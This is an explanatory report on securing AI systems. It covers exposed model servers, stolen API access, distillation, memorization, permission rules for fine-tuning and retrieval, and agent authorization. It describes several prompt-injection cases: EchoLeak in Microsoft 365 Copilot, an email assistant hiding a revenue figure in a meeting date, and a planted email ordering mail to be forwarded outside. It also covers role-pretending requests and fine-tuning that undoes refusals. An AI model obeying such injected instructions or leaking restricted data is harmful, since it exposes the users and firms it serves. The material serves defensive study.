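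In a more direct test, the security company Intruder took about 2 million hosts from certificate transparency logs, which are public registers of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and found 1 million exposed services, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in May. Intruder then sent "Hello" to Ollama servers that listed a model and required no authentication. A reply shows that outsiders can use the model. Intruder also found more than 90 exposed chatbot and workflow systems, in sectors including government and finance, where an outsider could have changed the instructions or read users' data.

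According to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 examined 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 55%. It looked for unfamiliar entries in each server's list of models. Somebody who only asks a model questions leaves no such entry, so the true share may be higher. But 3,091 servers had similar-looking markers in their lists, and a few automated scanners could have left most of those.

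The problem is probably growing. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found a 63% increase in exposed AI infrastructure over nine months. Exposed servers are reachable, but they may still have strong access controls.

Companies that use several models often route all requests through a gateway, a program that applies the same rules and limits to every application. This is good design, but it puts many secrets in one place. Microsoft (2026) points out in an analysis of LiteLLM, a common gateway program, that a gateway may hold its own master key and the keys to every model provider the company uses. The security company Wiz tested 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). All 294 required a key, so a survey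 that checked only for that requirement could have listed them as protected.

### Hijacked access

Security researchers call the unauthorized use of somebody else's model access LLMjacking, from "large language model" and "hijacking". The hijacker either finds an endpoint that requires no credentials or steals a valid key. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that in both cases the owner pays for the computing, and the hijacker stays anonymous and avoids the bans a provider would impose for abuse.

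Markovic's article describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected model. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. One operator sent the decoy instructions to plan and carry out break-ins elsewhere, so the owner of a real server could face questions about an attack as well as a bill.

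Stolen access to a model can leave the victim with a large bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes these cases, in which some criminals steal access and others resell it. A resale service called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which left the victim with costs of nearly $1 million.

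That is more than 1,000 calls a minute, at about $2 a call. Under the earlier example's limit of 4,900 calls in eight hours, the same theft would have cost about $10,000. A firm with heavy traffic can't set a limit that low for everything, which is another reason to give each program its own key. The contract program might need ten calls a minute even if the firm's customer chatbot needs a thousand.

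Revoking a stolen key seems to work once the owner notices the theft. Jet Night announced several outages, which Google's researchers attribute to victims discovering the thefts and cancelling their keys. Multifactor authentication helps less than one might expect, because some thieves steal the token that a service issues after login.

### Testing IBM's figure

We can't judge how much access controls help from the widely repeated finding in IBM's 2025 survey that 97% of organizations with an AI-related security incident lacked access controls for AI. We would also need the corresponding figure for organizations that had no incident. If 97% of those organizations lacked controls too, incidents were equally common with and without controls. If 99% lacked them, organizations with controls had incidents more often than those without.

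In the 2026 figures, about 20 of every 100 organizations reported an attack on their AI. About 18 of those 20 lacked controls, as did 60 of the 100 overall. So roughly 30% of organizations without controls (18 of 60) reported an attack, compared with roughly 5% of those with controls (2 of 40).

The survey does not establish that the controls caused a sixfold reduction. Besides the possible differences in wording, an organization that has just investigated an attack knows what it lacked, while one that has seen no attack may overrate its defences. Organizations that control access to AI probably also patch their software and train their staff better. The survey may also understate the benefit of the controls, because it covers only breached organizations and so leaves out any firm whose controls kept it entirely safe. The way access controls work is a better reason to believe in them than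 the survey is, since a server that refuses requests without a valid key stops people who don't have one.

### What a valid account still permits

A customer with a valid key can save the model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, can transfer some of the model's abilities without access to its weights. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

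Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

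These figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a rate limit on each account would do little. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts, where it saw shared payment methods, synchronized timing and variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times.

Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it used the report to argue for chip export limits it already supported. Outsiders cannot check the request data behind its attributions, and none of the three laboratories had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and distillation itself is harder to condemn than using false accounts.

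In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory that made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including these three. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the advisory also covered requests to OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. This partly supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. Anthropic wrote that MiniMax redirected its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release, while the advisory, in Paganini's summary, attributes such a switch to Moonshot. There may have been two such events, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

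A distilled copy is usually worth less than stolen weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American models but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kratsios and Anthropic both worry more that a copy is likely to lack the original model's safeguards.

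Anthropic responded partly by tightening identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. People with little money or institutional backing also use these routes. A student whose country issues documents that the checking software can't read, or a researcher without an employer, may fail a check that a well-funded fraudster passes by paying someone else to take it.

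Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. People ask models about their health, legal troubles and politics, and a vendor that holds their passport details can link those questions to their names, as can anyone who breaks into the vendor's records. The checks seem easier to justify for a model like Mythos, or for very heavy use, than for ordinary tasks such as writing a letter.

Vendors can instead look for suspicious behaviour, without asking customers for a passport. The advisory's warning signs include accounts that run day and night, log in from many addresses or reach their maximum use immediately. Paganini notes that a firm whose developers share an account could trigger several of these. Even an accurate detector would make many such mistakes, because fraud is rare. If 1,000 of a vendor's million accounts were fraudulent, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1%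 of the rest would flag 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones.

How much this matters depends on how the vendor treats suspected accounts. The advisory suggests giving them worse answers without telling them, so that they can't adapt. An honest customer who is locked out will complain, but one who gets worse answers may never find out.

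## Keeping a model from revealing data its user may not see

An employee with a valid key and the right entitlement can ask her firm's model anything, but she may not be allowed to see all the data its answers could reveal. When a firm fine-tunes a model on 10,000 documents, it gets a single set of weights with no record of which document each fact came from. The software therefore can't check the documents' lists of permitted readers when the model answers.

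### What a model retains

A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode the passage closely enough to give it a very high probability. Extraction means recovering the passage as text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. A researcher takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it outputs exactly the other 50. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% passes about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005. At 99% per token, it passes about 60% of the time. The test therefore misses anything looser than near-perfect reproduction, including paraphrase.

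Passing the test does not prove memorization either. A capable model can repeat a passage it has never seen if the prompt contains it, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers need to compare the success rate on training text with the rate on unseen text. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), some earlier estimates put the memorized share of training sequences between 0.1% and 10%. These are averages for particular models and procedures, and they vary a hundredfold, so they are little help to a firm that wants to know about its own files.

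How likely a fine-tuned model is to reveal a secret depends heavily on how often the secret appears in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that had preceded a secret and counted how often the answer contained the secret. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, they recovered 16% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. With Gemma-3-1B, they recovered almost nothing at ten copies but 62% at fifty. A firm therefore can't assume that a number of copies that is safe for one model is safe for another. Besides, a phone number in a sales manager's email signature will appear more than fifty times.

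Training a model to refuse does not necessarily remove what it has memorized. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, studied commercial models that normally refuse to reproduce copyrighted books. After being fine-tuned on other books, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some novels. That figure includes every match of five words or more, and when the training books were by a different author, about three quarters of the matched text was in runs of fewer than ten words. Still, the longest unbroken run exceeded 460 words. An employee with permission to fine-tune a firm's model may therefore be able to undo the refusals that keep it from revealing memorized data.

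Differentially private training limits how much any single training record can affect the model. The training software caps each example's influence and adds random noise. Adding or removing one record can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, where ε is a number the firm chooses. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. Capping influence without adding noise was unreliable. For Gemma-3-1B, it raised the extraction rate at fifty copies from 62% to 83%.

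The protection greatly reduced accuracy. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-3.2-1B fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma-2-2B from 87% to 74%. VaultGemma-1B fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Bhatt and colleagues, who described the leak from a firm-wide model, add that the guarantee covers single records, whereas a pay policy may run through hundreds of related documents. For a group of k records, the bound weakens to e^(kε). Even secrets with fifty copies stayed hidden in the experiment, which suggests that protection in practice can be stronger than the bound guarantees. But differential privacy hides a secret from everyone, including the personnel department, which wants a model that knows the pay policy.

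### Only what every reader may see

Bhatt and colleagues argue for a strict rule: a firm may give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its training data. If L(D) is the list of people who may read document D, the permitted users of a model are

users(M) = the intersection of L(D) over all documents D in the training data.

Suppose users a, b and c may read document A, while users b, c and d may read document B. A model fine-tuned on both documents may serve only b and c, because it might reveal something from B to user a or something from A to user d. A firm could instead train on A alone and serve a, b and c, or train on B alone and serve b, c and d.

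If every user of a model is allowed to read all the documents it was trained on, nobody has to measure how much it memorized. It makes no difference whether the model quotes a document, paraphrases it or draws a conclusion from it, because every user could have read the original. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, with one program selecting the training documents and another checking a user's name before passing on a request.

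For retrieval, the rule extends to everyone who will see the result. In the buyer's email to her steel supplier, the assistant may use a passage only if both of them may read it. Otherwise it must leave the passage out or ask her first. Both must also be allowed to use the model. No model tuned on the firm's files would qualify, so the assistant uses a general public one instead.

Asking an employee to approve the source documents an AI assistant uses is safer than asking her to approve the finished draft. Bhatt and colleagues describe an email assistant that follows a hidden instruction in an incoming message and encodes a confidential revenue figure as the date of a proposed meeting. The employee sees an ordinary date and approves the reply. A request to use the revenue report in an email about a meeting would look much stranger to her.

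### What the rule costs

The group of people allowed to see every training document can shrink quickly as documents are added. If each document excluded a random 1% of staff, a model trained on 100 documents could serve about 37% of staff (0.99^100), and one trained on 1,000 documents could serve practically nobody. Real permissions are far less random, since a few lists, such as "all staff" or "engineering", usually cover most files. The firm still has to choose between serving more people and training on more documents.

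Bhatt and colleagues propose choosing the combination of users and documents with the largest product. Take a firm with 1,000 staff, of whom 200 are engineers and 10 work in personnel. Everyone may read 2,000 documents, the engineers may read 15,000 more, and the personnel staff may read another 3,000. The choices are:

| Model for | Users | Documents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
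| Engineers | 200 | 17,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Personnel | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The engineers' model is chosen, and the other 800 people get no tuned model. The firm can prevent this by setting a minimum number of users, but the resulting company-wide model would learn nothing about engineering beyond what everyone can already read. The product also gives a lunch menu the same weight as a design manual. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding different weights as a later improvement.

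No known method finds the best combination quickly in every case, so the software uses a shortcut. For each distinct list of readers, it collects every document that all those readers may open, adds anyone else who may open all of those documents, and multiplies the number of readers by the number of documents. In the example with documents A and B, the shortcut misses the best answer. A's list and B's list each give three users and one document, for a product of 3. The model for b and c on both documents has a product of 4, but the software never computes it because no document has exactly b and c on its list. This matters less in a large firm where a few lists cover most documents.

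Changes in access are a bigger practical burden. If c loses access to document A, the firm has to take the model away from c at once or train a new one without A. With retrieval, the next search can apply the new access list. A sensible firm might therefore fine-tune on documents that nearly everyone may read and use retrieval for the restricted ones. Bhatt and colleagues prefer fine-tuning for teaching a model specialist knowledge, but they do not measure how much worse a model answers when the rule removes part of its training data.

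The rule is also stricter than what firms expect of people. A manager who has read a confidential sales forecast can still write to suppliers, and her employer relies on her to keep the forecast out of the letter. An assistant under the rule can't use the forecast even to choose an order quantity. This restriction seems reasonable as long as hidden instructions can redirect a model, but it rules out some of the work firms buy assistants to do.

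### One adapter per group

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) could give each of the 800 people without a tuned model one of their own, because each extra model needs few new weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model has a table W of d × d weights, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B (d × r) and A (r × d), so the model computes with W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights for every 16.8 million in the original table, or 0.8%.

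*Secure LLM inference*, an IBM blog post by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes a design with one adapter for each area of confidential data, such as finance or engineering. A gateway in front of the model identifies the user, checks which adapters their role, department and clearance allow, and picks the one that best fits the question. An engineer who asks for database code gets an answer based on the firm's own code, while a contractor who asks the same thing gets general programming advice from the unmodified base model.

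This arrangement can satisfy the strict rule only if everyone who may use an adapter may read everything in its training data. An adapter trained on all finance files breaks the rule if junior accountants can use it but may not see the merger plans. Venkatesh and colleagues argue for adapters partly because they consider permissions on whole documents too coarse. In their example, a partner, a contractor and an executive should get different amounts of detail about the same product plan. But an adapter trained on a whole department's documents is coarser still, so the firm would need a separate one for each level of detail. Venkatesh and colleagues report no measurements of leakage or answer quality.

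Questions that span departments are also awkward, because someone allowed to see both finance and engineering data needs an adapter trained on both or a way of combining two. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) notes that AdapterSwap, an earlier system, combines adapters when a question arrives, but that such methods often assume clear boundaries between areas of data.

### Filtering the search

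With retrieval, the documents stay outside the weights and keep their lists of readers. A search engine ranks passages by relevance, though, and the most relevant passage may be one the user is not allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for a secure search as

return document d to user u for question q only if relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

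where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. Arceo and Narsing work at Red Hat, a software company, and tested a store that several tenants (separate customers or departments) shared. When the search ignored the second condition, 98–100% of their test questions brought back another tenant's data.

Software can check permissions during the search, so that the database considers only permitted passages, or afterwards, by dropping forbidden passages from the results. Checking afterwards loses relevant passages that the user may read. For example, if the search returns the five best passages, the user may read 1% of the store, and permission is unrelated to relevance, an average of 0.05 passages remain. Arceo and Narsing found that with filtering after the search, the share of relevant passages that reached the user's top five fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2%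 in a store of 50,000.

Late checks may also be less safe. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, cites one in which late filtering exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with late filtering. The two studies probably counted different events, because a forbidden passage can leave the database without reaching the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers late filtering insufficient on its own because, once a forbidden passage has left the database, only that filter keeps it from the model.

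The database enforces an early check, and the application usually enforces a late one. Application code has a further weakness when a model can use many tools. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that with n tools and m tables of private data, programmers can forget the filter in on the order of n × m places, or about 600 for twenty tools and thirty tables. A missing filter causes no error message and the answer looks normal, so nobody complains. If the database applies the filter itself, a tool can't send a query without it. In one study covered by Liu, Wang and colleagues' survey, moving the filter into the database cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

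A filter in the database is still only as accurate as the labels on the passages. Each passage needs its own copy of the document's permissions, so a policy change may require updating thousands of copies. Some databases also run a query on all the data first and hide the forbidden rows afterwards. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that a legitimate user of such a database can sometimes infer hidden records from side effects such as response times. The risk is greater if users can write their own complex queries than if an application sends a few fixed kinds.

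Separate indexes avoid that side channel, because the search for one group never touches another group's data. The component that chooses the index for each request then enforces the access rules. The drawback is that the firm must build an index for each combination of permitted groups in use, or copy documents into several indexes. With 12 groups of staff, there could be up to 2^12 − 1 = 4,095 combinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends separate storage for the most sensitive classes. *Don't Stir the Pot!* (2026) proposes a compromise in which software copies and merges blocks of documents that the same people may read, up to a storage limit. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes attempts to build the policy into the list of numbers that represents each passage, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy.

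Filtering the search does not affect what the model learned in training, so a firm that both fine-tunes and retrieves needs a rule for each. Arceo and Narsing exclude what the model learned in training from their design's guarantees.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Several research groups have instead tried to make models follow access rules themselves. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two organizations with 20 roles each. One has a chief executive who directly supervises everyone else, and the other adds four department managers in between. The researchers trained models on 6,000 examples per dataset, each with a role, a request and the correct decision, then tested them on 1,000 requests. The models should have refused half of these, including requests for information above an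 employee's level and requests with nonexistent roles or garbled role names.

In two of the three designs, a classifier in front of the answering model decides whether to grant the request. This position makes the classifier a proper enforcement point, but its decisions are informed guesses. In the third design, the answering model itself decides whether to answer or refuse, and there is no enforcement point outside it.

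On data adapted from an existing collection of instructions, the systems granted 18–58% of the forbidden requests, with the best classifiers at the low end. The models that refused requests themselves granted 24–34% of the forbidden requests and refused 17–23% of the permitted ones. The task was somewhat artificial, because the researchers assigned access rights by grouping similar requests, not by how secret the information was. But some systems made similar or worse errors on invented office data, where the rights matched each role's duties.

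Klisura and colleagues tested models under more exact rules. They gave each of 233 databases four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. Models received a question in English and had to write a database query or refuse. In the one-step design, a single model handled both the query and the access decision. In the two-step design, one model wrote the query and a second, the verifier, checked it against the policy and allowed or blocked it. The verifier is the enforcement point between the first model and the data.

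The F1 score for refusals, 2PR/(P + R), combines precision P (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall R (the share of forbidden requests that the system refused). When the prompts contained no worked examples, the verifier raised F1 for all four models on both sets of databases. For GPT-4o-mini, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on the easier set and from 0.70 to 0.85 on the harder one. DeepSeek-R1's score on the easier set improved because it refused fewer permitted requests, even though the share of forbidden requests it refused fell from 92% in one step to 87% in two. Across all models, 5–16% of forbidden requests still passed the verifier.

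A third design, a model fine-tuned on the permissions, balanced safety and correct answers better. All three designs became less reliable as policies grew longer and more complex.

Klisura and colleagues graded the answers with an ordinary program that compares the tables and columns a question needs with the role's permissions. A company could replace the verifier with such a program, or with the database's own permissions, and avoid all of these mistakes. The experiment is therefore best read as a measure of how well models follow access rules where no exact check exists, such as in free text. *ARBITER* (2025) comes closer to testing this, using a model to filter both questions and answers according to the user's role. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that it reached an F1 of 0.89 over 389 queries, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94.

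Fixed filters that check only an answer's wording work poorly. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. It eliminated long copied passages, but a questioner who could adapt three questions to earlier answers still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B.

### Steering the model from inside

Another approach works on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a particular text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noticed that the same question produces recognizably different activations depending on the permissions that come with it. They built a test with 11,000 questions and five departments, including finance and legal, and used the pattern in four steps:

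1. For each department, they ran sample questions through the model and averaged the activations at a few middle layers. They call this average the department's anchor.
2. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations lie from the anchor of the user's own department.
3. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the software refuses.
4. In between, the software shifts the activations towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the others before the model continues.

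If h is the activation, c the user's anchor and c_j the anchor of a department the user may not see, the shifted activation is

h + α(c − h) − β Σ (c_j − h),

with α = 0.6 and β = 0.02 in the main experiments. The method needs no extra training, but it made answers 10–25% slower.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, trained a small correction for each level of permission. It found that permissions affect the activations mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT changes the activations only along a small set of these directions, which leaves the rest of the model's processing largely unchanged. The test used about 16,000 documents from a medical administration system, with four roles and four levels of access for each.

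In both methods, outside software supplies the user's role, and the control acts inside the model as it generates text. The table shows the results with no access rules, with the rules in the prompt, and with the activations shifted.

| Study and model | What the researchers counted | No rules | Rules in prompt | Activations shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Rate of restricted terms | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
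| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Rate of restricted terms | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-7B | Rate of restricted terms | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| Sun and colleagues, LLaMA3.1-8B | Answers that leaked | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Answers that leaked | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that their method produced up to 86.5% fewer violations than a model that had not been told the access rules, which corresponds to the fall from 0.036 to 0.005 for Gemma-7B. Compared with a model that had the rules in its prompt, the reduction was about 85% for Gemma-7B, 67% for Llama3-8B and 50% for Qwen3-8B. Their measure counts restricted terms in the answer, so it may miss restricted information that is paraphrased.

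The PERMIT results are more impressive, partly because the restricted information was in the model's input and the model could have repeated it. Accuracy fell only slightly on LLaMA3.1-8B, from an F1 of 0.85 with no rules to 0.83 with the correction. But the levels of access in this test corresponded to particular fields of a record, such as a patient's phone number, so ordinary software could have deleted the forbidden fields before the record reached the model. PERMIT would be more useful for documents in which permitted and forbidden facts appear in the same sentence, but these are harder to test.

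### Whether fewer violations amount to access control

A payroll system that opened one forbidden file in forty would count as broken, even though it blocked the other 97.5%. Conventional software has faults too, but a faulty permission check usually fails in the same way each time, so a programmer can find and fix it. Whether a model trained to refuse does so depends on the wording of the request, and the user can reword the request and try again.

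In Zhang and colleagues' tests, prompts in which users pretended to have another role still succeeded 8–10% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, the probability that at least one of twenty succeeds would be 1 − 0.91^20, or about 85%. PERMIT leaked in 1% of such tests on LLaMA3.1-8B, and the same calculation gives about 18% for twenty attempts and 63% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because a persistent user learns from failures, so the true figures could well be higher. A system that leaks nothing in 3,000 random tests could still have a true leak rate of up to about one in 1,000, and a busy assistant answers far more than 3,000 questions.

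Sun and colleagues describe PERMIT as strengthening existing access control rather than replacing it, and they do not claim a formal guarantee. They argue that conventional checks control whether information reaches the model but not what the model does with it. Klisura and colleagues likewise argue that a model's permissions must cover what it can infer as well as what it can retrieve.

Even strict document filters can fail to protect restricted data, because files that a user may read can reveal it when combined. Suppose an employee may read one file that lists the total pay of each department and another that lists how many people work in each. If a department has one member, the two files together reveal that person's salary, yet every filter lets both through. The employee could have worked out the salary herself, but an assistant that searches thousands of files makes this much easier.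 A model that has learned to withhold individual salaries might refuse to disclose it, whereas a list of permitted readers can't prevent the disclosure.

Database permissions and a model's learned refusals can work together if the refusals can only restrict access further. The database first removes everything the user may not read, and the model may then withhold more. A user who persuades the model not to refuse can still see only the files she was already allowed to open, so the worst remaining errors are awkward inferences from those files and unnecessary refusals.

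There is less evidence that learned refusals catch such inferences. Klisura and colleagues scored access to tables and columns, Almheiri and colleagues scored whether a role could make a request, and Zhang and colleagues counted restricted terms. The PERMIT test gave the model the restricted facts, so the model did not need to infer them. Zhang and colleagues also say their method may do badly on some kinds of questions, including those that combine information from several departments.

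## Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent can delete a restricted file or email it to an outsider if its tools allow it, while a model that only answers questions can only reveal what the file contains. Whoever installs an agent therefore has to decide whose permissions it will use.

### Borrowed permissions and its own

An agent with delegated access acts for a particular user and has at most that user's permissions. An agent with its own identity has a separate account with its own roles, similar to a service account.

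Delegated access suits the buyer's assistant, which works only when she asks for something. An agent that sorts incoming invoices overnight has no user whose permissions it can use, so it needs its own account. That account can have narrower permissions than any employee's, such as reading one folder and writing to one table. If the same agent also answers questions for the whole firm, its account must cover everything that any of its users need. A buyer who is not allowed to open the payroll file could then get its contents by asking the agent, unless the software also checks her permissions.

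People often let agents use their credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes users who share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts on their own computers. If an agent then deletes a file, the log shows that the user deleted it. Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, which often grant access to a whole service. Shared credentials contributed to a 2026 incident in OpenAI's test environment.

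NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and binding them to the user or system that operates it. The log can then record which user or system the agent acted for, and an administrator can block the agent without blocking that user or system. Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA and partner agencies also recommend a distinct identity and tightly scoped privileges for every agent.

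### A delegated request

Suppose the buyer asks her assistant to summarize this week's emails about steel deliveries and send the summary to her manager. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for delegating access, the request goes roughly as follows:

1. The login service shows the buyer what the assistant needs, which is permission to read her mail and to send mail for her. She consents.
2. The service issues a token that identifies the buyer, the assistant, the permitted operations (the scope), the one service that should accept it, and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away.
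3. The model writes a tool call to read the emails. The software around the model attaches the token, so the token never has to appear in the model's input.
4. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for it, that the scope includes reading mail, and that the buyer may open this mailbox.
5. The service returns the emails and logs both identities. The later call to send the summary goes through the same checks.

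An AI agent may take only those actions that are both permitted to the user and within the token's scope.

An AI agent can make many calls a minute, so a permission that lasts an hour can cover a large number of them. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that authorizes each tool call separately. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent can get it only if it already holds a token for reading the balance. One program decides whether to issue the token, and a gateway in front of the tool verifies it. Issuing and verifying a token took about 0.15 milliseconds in total, so these checks add little delay.

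Agents also hand work to other agents. Suresh and Gao let an agent pass on a permission only for the same action on the same resource. If b is the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed, the new token must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Permissions can therefore shrink along a chain of agents but never grow, and every chain comes to an end.

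### The confused deputy

None of these checks can detect a confused deputy, which is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on that party's behalf. The problem is older than AI agents. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to a billing file because it charges users for its time. A user without that permission names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

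The classic remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that grants one specific permission. If the user must give the compiler a token for the output file instead of just its name, the compiler can write only where the user may write. This works because the compiler can keep the user's token separate from its own permissions.

A language model can't keep instructions and data apart, which is why prompt injection works. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can mark data as data, scan for suspicious text, or train models to give priority to genuine instructions, but in the NCSC's view all of these try to add a distinction that the model itself doesn't make. The evidence so far supports that view. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that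 bypassed a combination of two such defences every time and twelve others with similar ease.

### Reading mail and sending mail

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the buyer's request. One of the week's emails is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. The buyer has permitted the assistant to read and send mail, so if the model follows the instruction, the token is valid for both actions and a confidential message leaves the firm. Neither permission was excessive, because the task needed both.

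Static separation of duty addresses a similar problem among people by barring anyone from holding two roles that are dangerous together. Suresh and Gao's policy language has an equivalent rule for agents, and a companion program checks the rules before anyone uses them. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and found that the policy prohibited six and that none of the rest joined sensitive data to an outside channel. It also found that two of the rules together made it impossible to delete a customer's record. For the buyer, a ban on combining "read mail" with "send mail" would stop both the leak and the summary.

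An AI agent can leak data if it has access to private data, is exposed to malicious text, and has a way to send data out. The software developer Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but a way to send data out can be hard to remove because it may not appear in any list of permissions.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported such a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an outsider needed only to email an employee of the target firm. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email alongside internal files, and confidential data could leak through the answer without anyone clicking on anything.

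Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so the permission check on retrieval worked as intended. It also couldn't send email by itself. An attacker could still get data out because the program that displayed Copilot's answer could load content from other sites. An administrator who reviewed Copilot's permissions would not have found this route. Microsoft had three protections: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and an allowlist of sites from which the answer could load content. The first two missed the attack, and the allowlist included a Microsoft service that could relay requests to other sites.

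Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft from a product in use. That claim seems overstated, since the only known theft was a demonstration by researchers, and Willison wrote that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen products.

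According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes strip certain links and images from incoming mail and reportedly let firms keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Removing the untrusted text is more reliable than improving the filter, but it also prevents Copilot from using what the steel supplier wrote.

### Permissions for one task

Firms can instead limit an agent's permissions to what the current task requires. If the buyer asks only for a summary, the assistant gets no permission to send mail, and the stranger's sentence has no effect. When the task does require sending mail, the restriction has to cover the recipient as well as the tool. In Suresh and Gao's system, a policy's writer can mark an argument such as the recipient as sensitive, and the software refuses any value for it that appears only in untrusted text. It accepts the manager's address, which the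 buyer supplied, and refuses the stranger's.

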